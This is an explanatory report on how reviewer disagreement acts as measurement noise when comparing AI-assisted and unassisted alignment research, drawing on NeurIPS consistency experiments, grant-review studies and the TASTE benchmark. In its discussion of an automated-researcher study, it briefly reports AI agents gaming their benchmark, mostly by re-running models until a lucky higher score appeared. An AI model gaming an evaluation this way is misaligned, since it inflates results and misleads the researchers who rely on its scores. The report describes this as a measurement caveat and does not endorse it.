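# Reviewer Disagreement as Measurement Noise in Quality Scores for Alignment Research

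## How reviewers' scores are used to compare AI-assisted and unassisted alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and how to detect when they don't. It produces papers, experiments, research proposals and arguments about whether a particular system is safe to release. Researchers increasingly use AI models for this work, and a leading proposal for aligning systems more capable than humans is to have AI agents do a growing share of it. People weighing that proposal want to know whether AI-assisted research is better or worse than unassisted research. There is often no answer key, so the comparison relies on expert reviewers who score both kinds of work.

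The reviewers often disagree by more than the difference being studied between AI-assisted and unassisted research. Their disagreement acts like measurement error. Having more reviewers score each output averages out some of this error but not all of it, and both kinds can change how large the difference appears.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so anyone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

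Most researchers who work on making models more capable can train a model, run it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model would take a harmful action, but they can't safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They therefore measure stand-ins, such as behaviour in staged tests, signals from inside the model, or results on weaker models, and then make imprecise judgments about what those stand-ins imply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of judgments about AI safety proposals, likewise uses human preferences because many safety questions can't be checked automatically.

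People can agree on fuzzy judgments. Hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for a picture of a bus, yet people agree about which pictures contain one. The troublesome cases are the ones Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgment is systematically flawed. Reviewers who share a blind spot can agree and all be wrong, so measuring their disagreement will not reveal the error.

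Researchers can do without reviewers where a benchmark exists. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures of small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers with up to eight hours each supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven.

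The result is clear, but the comparison is less clean than it looks. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Some of the agents tried to exploit this noise. Of 39 cases of cheating, 26 consisted of re-running the same model to get a higher score by chance. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model as grader, so their scores still depend on a kind of reviewer. The conclusion covers only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, which leaves out most of the fuzzy work.

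### The basic comparison

For fuzzy work, researchers usually collect AI-assisted and unassisted outputs, remove anything that identifies which is which, and have several reviewers score each one. They then report the difference between the two mean scores, or a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which reviewers prefer the AI-assisted output.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, made a similar comparison outside alignment, using proposals written entirely by AI rather than with its help. For each of eight physics projects, one human and three AI models wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four reviewers scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. The human plans averaged 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51, but the reviewers rated the human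 plan above the average AI plan in five of the eight projects, a win rate of 38% for the AI plans. The two summaries differ because a few weak human plans, one of which scored only 2.4, pulled the human mean down, whereas the win rate doesn't depend on the size of each win or loss.

The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so their opinions about AI writing could have affected their scores.

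*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI-assisted and unassisted work, using 70 one-page proposals that student teams wrote on language-processing and machine-learning questions. Teams wrote 36 with AI collaboration and 34 with human collaborators only. The AI-assisted proposals scored 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40, so the result is compatible with an effect of 0.3 points in either direction. The study could not produce a meaningful win rate, because reviewers ranked proposals only within a research question and the two conditions shared a question in only one case out of 20. With so few shared questions, the difference in mean scores also includes the effect of any difference between the questions.

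The result of a comparison can also depend on whether each review or each project counts as one observation. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas that came either from human experts or from a language model, and 58 blinded reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Projects built on human ideas averaged 4.00 out of 10 overall and those built on AI ideas 3.41. This difference was statistically significant when each review was a separate data point (p = 0.01) but not when each project was (p = 0.175). Switching from a one-sided to a two-sided test explains part of the change, but not most of it. Four or five reviews of the same project provide much less information about AI ideas in general than reviews of four or five different projects would.

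### The four parts of a score

It helps to write each score as a sum:

**score = underlying quality + leniency + stable disagreement + random error**

Underlying quality is the average score an output would get from every reviewer in a stated population, so it may change if the population does. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. Stable disagreement is a reviewer's lasting tendency to rate particular outputs, or kinds of output, differently from other reviewers. Random error is the part of the score that would change if the same reviewer judged the same output afresh. Statisticians also use this equation outside research review. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* applies it to physicians' treatment decisions with and without AI help.

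Suppose that three reviewers, who for simplicity are the whole population of interest, score four outputs from 1 to 10. Two outputs are interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and two are theory. Each cell shows the four parts added in the same order as in the equation.

| Output | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: AI-assisted, interpretability | 7 + 1 + 1 + 0 = **9** | 7 + 0 + 0 − 1 = **6** | 7 − 1 − 1 − 2 = **3** | 6 |
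| A2: AI-assisted, theory | 5 + 1 − 1 + 1 = **6** | 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = **5** | 5 − 1 + 1 − 1 = **4** | 5 |
| U1: unassisted, interpretability | 6 + 1 + 1 − 1 = **7** | 6 + 0 + 0 + 1 = **7** | 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = **4** | 6 |
| U2: unassisted, theory | 4 + 1 − 1 + 0 = **4** | 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = **5** | 4 − 1 + 1 − 1 = **3** | 4 |

Reviewers 1 and 3 differ in leniency, with Reviewer 1 generous by a point and Reviewer 3 harsh by a point. Reviewer 1 also favors interpretability over theory, while Reviewer 3 has the opposite preference. So if both scored A1 and U2 again with no random error, Reviewer 1 would still put A1 five points ahead and Reviewer 3 only one. The −2 in Reviewer 3's score for A1 is random error, perhaps because Reviewer 3 was tired and missed a key experiment.

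The AI-assisted outputs average 6 in underlying quality and the unassisted ones 5, but their scores average 5.5 and 5, which is only half the true difference. Random error accounts for the other half point. Leniency doesn't affect the difference, because every reviewer scored every output and a generous reviewer raises both conditions equally. Stable disagreement doesn't affect it either, because each condition happens to contain one interpretability output and one theory output. If each reviewer compares the two interpretability outputs and then the two theory outputs, the AI-assisted one wins three times, loses twice and ties once. That is a win rate of 60% excluding the tie, compared with the 100% that underlying quality alone would give.

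If Reviewer 1 scores only the AI-assisted outputs and Reviewer 3 only the unassisted ones, the means become 7.5 and 3.5. Of that four-point gap, one point is real, two come from leniency and one comes from random error. Few studies would divide the work that badly, but many give different outputs to different reviewers, and then leniency no longer cancels exactly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto addressed this by also computing the average gap between AI and human ideas for each reviewer who had scored both. The AI ideas led in novelty by 0.80 points over all reviews and 0.94 within reviewers, so differences in leniency did not create that lead.

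In a real study, we would see only the bold totals, not the sums behind them. If each reviewer scores each output once, we can still estimate leniency because it affects the reviewer's whole column. But we can't separate stable disagreement from random error, because both end up in a single remainder, as *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* explains for test scores.

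### Three measures of agreement

**Reliability** is the share of the variance in scores that comes from underlying quality, from 0 to 1. Researchers usually estimate it as an intraclass correlation, which compares how far apart the outputs' averages lie with how much the scores scatter around them. For the twelve scores above, the standard calculation attributes a variance of 0.44 to quality, 2.08 to leniency and 1.42 to the remainder. The reliability of a single score is then 0.44 / (0.44 + 2.08 + 1.42), or 0.11. If leniency cancels, as it does when everyone scores everything, it drops out of the denominator and reliability rises to 0.24. Averaging three reviewers divides the remainder by three and brings the figure to 0.48. So "the reliability" of one small table can be 0.11 or 0.48, and a paper that reports an intraclass correlation without its type has not reported very much. (Four outputs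 are also far too few for a good estimate. The qualities that went into the table have a variance of 1.67, not 0.44.)

Reliability depends on the outputs as well as the reviewers. If reviewers' errors have a variance of 1, their reliability is 0.80 on a mixed batch whose quality has a variance of 4. It falls to 0.50 on a batch of similar outputs whose quality has a variance of 1, even though the reviewers judge just as well.

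**Cohen's kappa** measures how often two reviewers choose the same category, corrected for chance agreement. If they agree on a share *p* of the outputs and would agree on a share *c* by chance alone, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Reinstein (2025) explains in *Unjournal data update* that the correction is needed because two people who pick one of six journal tiers at random will agree one time in six. Unweighted kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5, though weighted versions penalise larger gaps more. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each category is. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, and kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the eyes pass but 0.77 when passes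 and failures are about equal.

**Pairwise agreement** is how often two reviewers prefer the same output in a pair. When ties are left out, chance agreement is 50%. The measure ignores reviewers' leniency and the size of the gaps between outputs' scores, and leaving out ties can discard a lot of data. In the table above, Reviewers 1 and 3 can be compared on six pairs of outputs, but two pairs are left out because Reviewer 3 scored both outputs equally. The reviewers agree on two of the remaining four.

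These measures can give opposite results. If one reviewer scores four proposals 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they rank the proposals identically but agree on none of the scores.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 100% |
| Reliability of one score, leniency set aside | 1.00 |
| Reliability of one score, leniency counted as error | 0.77 |
| Kappa, larger misses penalised by their square | 0.71 |
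| Kappa on a yes/no decision (3 or more is a yes) | 0.50 |
| Kappa on exact scores | −0.23 |

If one reviewer always scores one point higher than the other, an author could truthfully report perfect agreement or agreement worse than chance, depending on the statistic used. Which statistic matters depends on how the study assigns outputs to reviewers. The gap doesn't affect a comparison of two conditions if both reviewers score every output, but it makes the comparison less reliable if each reviewer scores a different half.

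Real data show the same thing in milder form. When most proposals get similar scores, a judge can stay near the average without being able to tell good from bad. Chen and colleagues compared AI judges with the average score of their human panel. GPT-4.1 missed that average by 0.48 points, while individual human reviewers missed it by 0.57. The model ordered 80.5% of proposal pairs as the panel did, against 83.1% for the humans, but its weighted kappa was only 0.35. The human figures are slightly too favorable because each reviewer's own score is part of the panel average. Qwen 2.5 72B missed the average by 0.58 points, practically as close as a human, but its rankings had almost no relation to the panel's.

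A judge can agree fairly well with others on all of these measures and still favour one of the two conditions being compared. GPT-4.1, the AI judge closest to the human panel on most of these measures, scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.18 points higher in overall quality than the unassisted ones, while the panel found a difference of 0.04. A bias of that size barely changes an agreement statistic, but it is more than four times the difference the panel found.

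## How much reviewers of machine-learning papers and grant proposals disagree

The most direct way to measure how much a score depends on the reviewers is to have two independent groups score the same work. The organisers of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a major machine-learning conference, have done this twice. Alignment researchers submit papers to the same conferences, so the results are a reasonable first guess for alignment work. Estimates from ordinary conference reviews and from grant proposals depend on more assumptions.

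### The two NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the conference received 1,678 submissions, and the organisers sent a random tenth of them to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment, which they ran as that year's program chairs. They split the reviewers into two groups at random. They split the area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and help decide its fate, by hand so that both groups covered the necessary expertise. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and the authors replied to both sets of reviews. The 166 papers that completed the process came out like this:

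| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, and agreed on the other 74.1%, but two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. Committees choosing at random at those rates would both accept 6.9% of the papers and both reject 54.5%, so they would agree on 61.3% overall (the parts are rounded). Kappa is then (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33. Random committees would have disagreed on about 64 papers, so reviewing the papers reduced disagreement by a third compared with chance.

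Most of the public reaction concerned the finding that Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted. A different committee would therefore have changed about half the accepted papers, compared with about three-quarters for committees that accepted papers at random. Because the sample is small, Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept anywhere from 38% to 64%.

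Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. They sent 882 papers to two committees without the committees knowing. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions. Kappa was 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The two committees' average scores for a paper had a correlation of 0.586, compared with 0.55 in 2014. The 2021 correlation was already 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers.

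The 23.0% is probably a little low. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the analysis counts these as agreements although no committee decided on them. Without these papers, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6% (203 of 764) and kappa falls to 0.31. But some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy had the better reviews, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This may have increased disagreement between the committees.

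Some of the 203 split decisions involved little real disagreement. The organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, asked what had happened, and received feedback on 99 of the split papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% conceded that the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

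If the near-misses that area chairs had marked as borderline count as agreement, the split rate falls to 16.0%. A borderline paper that gets 5.4 from one committee and 5.6 from another produces a split decision but hardly any difference in score. Studies that compare AI-assisted and unassisted work usually record scores and don't need a yes or a no, so the correlation of 0.586 is a better guide to their noise than the split rate is.

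### Why a 23% split is also a 50% turnover

The two headline figures sound as if they came from different experiments, but they differ only in the denominator. Suppose each committee accepts 22 papers out of 100 and the two lists share 11. Each list then contains 11 papers that the other lacks. The committees split on 22 of the 100 papers, which is 22%, while 11 of the 22 accepted papers would change with the committee, which is 50%. The 67 papers that both committees reject make the first figure look good and don't enter the second at all. In general,

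**turnover = split rate / (2 × acceptance rate)**

and for 2021 this gives 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 0.51.

The formula also suggests why a stricter conference has higher turnover. Suppose the two committees' average scores follow a normal distribution with the 2021 correlation of 0.586, and each committee accepts its top-scoring papers. The committees judge equally well in every row of this table, and only the acceptance rate changes.

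| Share accepted | Split decisions | Turnover | Turnover if committees chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 22.7% | 22% | 49% | 77% |
| 10% | 12% | 62% | 90% |
| 3% | 4% | 75% | 97% |

At the actual acceptance rate, the calculation gives a turnover of 49%, very close to the observed figure. A paper ranks highly with a committee through a mix of quality and luck. As the bar rises, the typical accepted paper has had more luck, which a new set of reviewers won't reproduce. The split rate falls at the same time because both committees reject nearly everything, so a very selective process can look more consistent while its choices become more arbitrary.

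NeurIPS selects its top papers for talks, called orals and spotlights. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, compares two committees' decisions on the same 882 papers. One committee recommended 25 papers as spotlights and the other recommended 23, and each rejected 13 of the other's. If the conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. They would have disagreed on only 48 of the 882 papers (5.4%), but 89% of their combined selections would have been rejected by the other committee.

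Random lists of that length would share about one paper, and the normal calculation predicts about seven. The shortfall from seven to three could easily be chance, or it could be because the chairs considered things besides the scores, such as whether a talk would interest a broad audience. Reviewers' ethics warnings were similarly inconsistent. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

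A study that counted how many AI-assisted and unassisted proposals reach a panel's top 5% would rely on the noisiest part of the reviewers' judgment. Comparing average scores would usually be more informative because it uses every proposal.

### Estimates from ordinary reviews

Duplicating reviews takes a lot of extra work. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, October 2026) describes the 2014 and 2021 experiments as still the only direct measurements of what a different committee would decide. Huang tried to get the same information from 134,912 public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2017 to 2025.

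The model assumes that each reviewer's impression of a paper is the paper's quality plus noise, on a continuous scale, and that the reviewer then picks the matching category on the review form. The estimated share of variance due to quality is larger when reviewers of the same paper give similar scores and different papers get different ones. Quality explained 38% of the variance in these impressions in 2021, 58% in 2017, and 41% to 48% in the other years. The data don't identify reviewers, so differences in leniency count as noise.

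Huang then simulated pairs of committees and compared them with the real ones at NeurIPS 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per committee, probably the usual number that year, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers and the real ones on 26.6%, a gap unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008). The estimate therefore failed its main check, because it overstated how consistent reviewers were. With three reviewers, the simulated committees disagreed on 24.0% of papers, which is compatible with the experiment (p ≈ 0.15).

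There are two plausible reasons the simulation understates disagreement. First, ICLR's public scores date from after the reviewers had seen each other's reviews and discussed the paper. If their scores converged, the model wrongly attributes the convergence to the paper's quality. Second, the simulation leaves out any randomness in the area chair's decision. Adding some raises the split rate from 21.9% to 25.7%, which would close most of the gap. But this randomness can't explain the whole mismatch, because the simulated committees' average scores also had too high a correlation (0.67, against the real 0.59), and area chairs' decisions don't affect those scores. Some of the mismatch may also reflect differences between the two conferences.

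The check was also much better at detecting an estimate that is too high than one that is too low. When Huang set the share from quality to 20%, the simulated split rate was 25.6%, which also fits the experiment. The true share could therefore be lower than 38%.

The 2014 program chairs' calibration model looks too optimistic in the same way. It attributes about half the variance of a single score to quality, which implies a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three reviewers' scores, but the correlation in the experiment was 0.55.

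For ICLR 2025, doubling the number of reviewers per committee from two to four lowers the simulated rate of split decisions from 30.3% to 24.2%, a reduction of about a fifth.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, instead measured pairwise agreement, to get a human benchmark for an AI judge of research ideas. They used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in computer science, physics, medicine and the social sciences. For two papers at the same conference, they checked whether one set of scores (say, from each paper's first reviewer) favoured the same paper as another set (from each paper's second reviewer). The two sets favoured the same paper 61.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

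Different people reviewed the two papers in each pair, so a generous reviewer could change the result. Two reviewers who each read both papers would probably agree somewhat more often. But Beygelzimer and colleagues report that even NeurIPS co-authors, who know their papers intimately, disagreed about a third of the time when ranking the papers they had written together. More careful reading alone is therefore unlikely to eliminate such disagreement.

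All of these figures concern papers written mostly or entirely by humans. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on AI-written ones. FARS is a system that produces machine-learning papers without human intervention, from the idea to the manuscript. It wrote 166 papers, including 13 on AI safety and alignment, and volunteers reviewed 140 of them on a scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviews, 28.4% got identical ratings, 47.4% had a gap of one step between the highest and lowest rating, and 24.2% had a larger gap. The average gap was 2.00 points.

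Tang and colleagues consider this normal for peer review, and the gap in points is normal. But 74% of the ratings were a 2 or a 4 and none was above 6, so reviewers had little room to differ. If they had drawn their ratings at random from the same distribution, about 22% of the papers would still have received identical ratings, and the average gap would have been about 2.3 points. The real reviewers agreed only slightly more than that. Reviewers also reported using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summarising, which may have made some reviews more alike for reasons unrelated to the paper.

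A coarse scale can also make reviewers appear to agree. In 2020 ICLR used only four possible scores, and 23.7% of papers got the same score from every reviewer. In the other years that share was between 4.7% and 13.1%.

### Grant proposals

Reviewers of grant proposals, like reviewers of much alignment work, must judge research before anyone has done it. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and analysed how 43 reviewers judged 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

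*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in the score they gave for a given number of weaknesses. Some of this difference is leniency, which would cancel out if every reviewer scored every proposal.

The slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) report agreement among grant reviewers who met in panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Each panel had settled on a shared view, but these views differed between panels. Measuring agreement within only one panel would have made the scores look fairly reliable.

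Larger studies of grants find low but not zero agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite earlier estimates of a single reviewer's reliability of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. They also analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The average intraclass correlations were 0.50 to 0.65, and reviewers disagreed modestly more in some research areas than in others. If those correlations describe the average of an application's four or five reviews, a single review would have a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

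We can convert most of these results to the reliability of one review, *r*. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviews as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so we can solve for *r* from the correlation between two committees. For pairwise agreement, if scores were normally distributed without ties, two reviews would agree on a share 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs, which we can also solve for *r*.

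| Data | Source | Reported figure | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | Cortes and Lawrence | Committee correlation of 0.55, adjusted for leniency | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Beygelzimer and colleagues | Committee correlation of 0.586 | 0.26 (four reviewers) or 0.32 (three) |
| 46 conferences | Bao and colleagues | Pairwise agreement of 61% | 0.34 |
| ICLR 2017–2025 | Huang | Share of variance from quality | 0.38–0.58, probably too high |
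| US National Science Foundation | Hesselberg and colleagues | Single-reviewer reliability | 0.17–0.37 |

The conversions are rough, but a reliability of about 0.3 for one review fits most of the evidence. Three such reviews combined would have a reliability of 0.56. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take between 6 and 15 reviewers per application at the reliability levels in the earlier grant studies, which is more than most studies of AI-assisted research can get.

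### When all the proposals are good

Pier and colleagues found no agreement, while others find some. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee argue in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that the choice of applications could explain the difference. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they were probably similar in quality. As noted earlier, such similarity lowers reliability, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

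Suppose ten proposals have underlying quality of 45, 50, 55 and so on up to 90 on a 100-point scale, and reviewers' errors, including leniency, have a variance of 300. A typical error is then about 17 points.

| Proposals in the study | Variance of quality | Reliability of one review | Reliability of three reviews averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten (45 to 90) | 206 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Best five (70 to 90) | 50 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
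| Best three (80 to 90) | 17 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In a small study, the estimated reliability can easily be zero even when the true reliability isn't. Researchers estimate the variance of quality by subtracting the spread that reviewers' errors alone would produce from the spread between the proposals' average scores. With the best five proposals and three reviewers each, the difference is zero or negative about a third of the time.

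Erosheva and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Three reviewers had scored each of 72 biomedical proposals, and the reliability of a single review was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. When they kept only the top-scoring proposals, the estimates were much lower, and several were exactly zero. Zero was a plausible result whenever they kept less than the top 20% of proposals.

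Selection has a somewhat stronger effect in this illustration than in Pier and colleagues' study, because Erosheva and colleagues selected the top proposals using the same scores whose reliability they then estimated. That narrows the spread of average scores more than selecting by someone else's scores would. But they are still right that finding zero reliability among funded applications doesn't show that reviewers can't tell good applications from bad ones. Pier and colleagues had themselves warned that their result might not apply to the whole pool of applications.

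A funder that can support only one application in ten needs reviewers to distinguish among the good applications, where their reliability is low. Erosheva and colleagues think we can't tell from existing data how well reviewers could do this, because funders had asked them to score the full range of quality. Reviewers might do better if they knew that every proposal was strong and had to distinguish among them.

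*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, with a hypothetical cut-off for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Yet the same pairs' scores were closer together for the top applications, so the agreement rates alone don't show that reviewers recognise bad work but can't agree on good work, as people often conclude from this sort of evidence. Agreement on the top applications was low partly because the fundable scores covered a narrow band, from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale where 1 is best, so a small difference could move an application across the cut-off.

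Restriction of range may also affect a result from NeurIPS 2014. Cortes and Lawrence found that review scores didn't predict later citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05) and predicted them weakly among rejected ones (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. They may well be right, but accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and that narrow range alone would lower the correlation.

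Studies of AI-assisted alignment research will often be in the same position as Pier and colleagues' study, because they recruit capable researchers and most of the outputs are decent. A reliability figure from a conference would then be too high. Suppose one review has a reliability of 0.30 for conference submissions, and the standard deviation of quality among the study's outputs is half as large. The variance of quality is then a quarter as large, and reliability falls to 0.10. Pairwise agreement falls from about 60% to 53%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in a small study.

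Adding some weak outputs to the batch would raise both numbers without making reviewers better at judging the good ones. The size of reviewers' errors in points is more useful to report, because it doesn't depend directly on which outputs are in the study.

Low reliability also does less damage to a comparison of two averages than to a ranking of individual outputs. In a study that scores 20 AI-assisted and 20 unassisted outputs on the 100-point scale, with three different reviewers for each output, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 5.5 points if quality varies as much as in the full set of ten proposals, and 3.9 points if it varies only as much as in the best five. The second figure is smaller because there is less risk that one condition gets the better outputs by luck. The comparison therefore becomes more precise even though the reliability of one review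 drops from 0.41 to 0.14. At that lower reliability, a ranking of the 40 individual outputs would be close to worthless.

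## How much alignment reviewers disagree, and whether discussion helps

Conference and grant reviews give only indirect evidence of how much reviewers of alignment research disagree. Two teams have measured it more directly. Baig and colleagues had AI safety researchers score research proposals. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had researchers rate arguments on philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Both teams wanted human judgments reliable enough to test AI models against, so both had their reviewers discuss disagreements and revise their scores.

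### Proposals scored by safety researchers

TASTE, the benchmark that Baig and colleagues built, began with 135 research proposals of about 280 words each. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, three for each of 45 prompts. One prompt was about what research could help anticipate attacks that a safety test hadn't covered. The ten reviewers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety and came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research center.

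Four reviewers reviewed each prompt. Each first worked alone and gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partner and revised their feedback. For every five prompts, reviewers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes with their partner, or six minutes per proposal alone and four together.

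Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking each case where a reviewer scored one proposal above another and checking whether the two reviewers in the other pair did the same, leaving out ties. Checking against the reviewer's own partner would have been misleading, because people who have just talked to each other tend to agree. In Carnes and Pier's grant panels, for example, discussion produced strong agreement within panels but none between them.

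The table shows how often reviewers agreed on two proposals for the same prompt, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Reviewer's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The starting figure of 53% is barely better than chance. The conversion used for conference reviews gives a reliability of about 0.1 for one review, compared with roughly 0.3 at conferences. But the margin of error is at least five percentage points either way, so the reliability could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.3. The true margin is wider because a disagreement between two reviewers can count twice, once when each is checked against the other.

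The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart. The model wrote 80 proposals per prompt, an AI grader kept the best of each batch of four, and an AI agent with some human guidance picked the final three for quality and variety. Of all the scores reviewers gave, 72% were a 2 or a 3. This is the same restriction of range that lowered reviewers' agreement on funded grant applications.

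Experts outside alignment have agreed more about AI-written proposals. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts' scores for 72 research ideas had an average correlation of 0.57. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56. Two reviewers with that correlation would agree on which proposal is better in about 69% of pairs, as often as TASTE's reviewers did after discussion and filtering. However, the ideas came from six AI systems in the first study and nine in the second, so they probably varied more in quality than proposals from a single system, which would make agreement easier. The comparison doesn't show that safety researchers are worse judges than other experts.

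### What discussion changed

Overall agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion, although a drop that small could easily be chance. Agreement rose only among reviewers with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues emphasize the rise from 53% to 68%, but six of those 15 points come from excluding the less confident reviewers before any discussion, and the other nine come from what happened afterwards.

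That nine-point gain is based on very few judgments. Strongly confident reviewers agreed with the other pair in about 41 of 70 comparisons before discussion and about 39 of 58 after it. The number of agreements hardly changed, while disagreements fell from about 29 to about 19. Even if every comparison were independent, the gain's margin of error would be about 17 points.

Disagreements could have disappeared in two ways. Some reviewers had misread a proposal and may have corrected their mistakes. Or a reviewer who met resistance may have reported lower confidence, or moved two scores closer together, without coming to agree with anyone. Either change would remove the comparison from the strong-confidence figure.

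One of the discussions that Baig and colleagues describe went the second way. A reviewer with strong confidence preferred a proposal for a basic check on whether jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) leave traces. The other reviewer thought this proposal was unoriginal and preferred another. They agreed to disagree, but the first reviewer ended up giving both proposals a 3. Because that is a tie, the comparison no longer counts as a disagreement with anyone.

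The figures for less confident reviewers also fit this explanation. Their agreement, with weak and medium confidence combined, fell from about 52% to 44%, as we would expect if discussion moved disputed comparisons from the strong-confidence group into these two. Chance could also explain the fall, and the published totals don't show which individual judgments moved.

Baig and colleagues checked whether discussion did more than pool two opinions. They averaged the scores that strongly confident reviewers had given alone with their partners' first scores. The averages agreed with the other pair 57% of the time (44 comparisons), slightly less often than the unaveraged scores at 59%. Agreement after actual discussion was 68%, so they conclude that discussion added information missing from the first scores.

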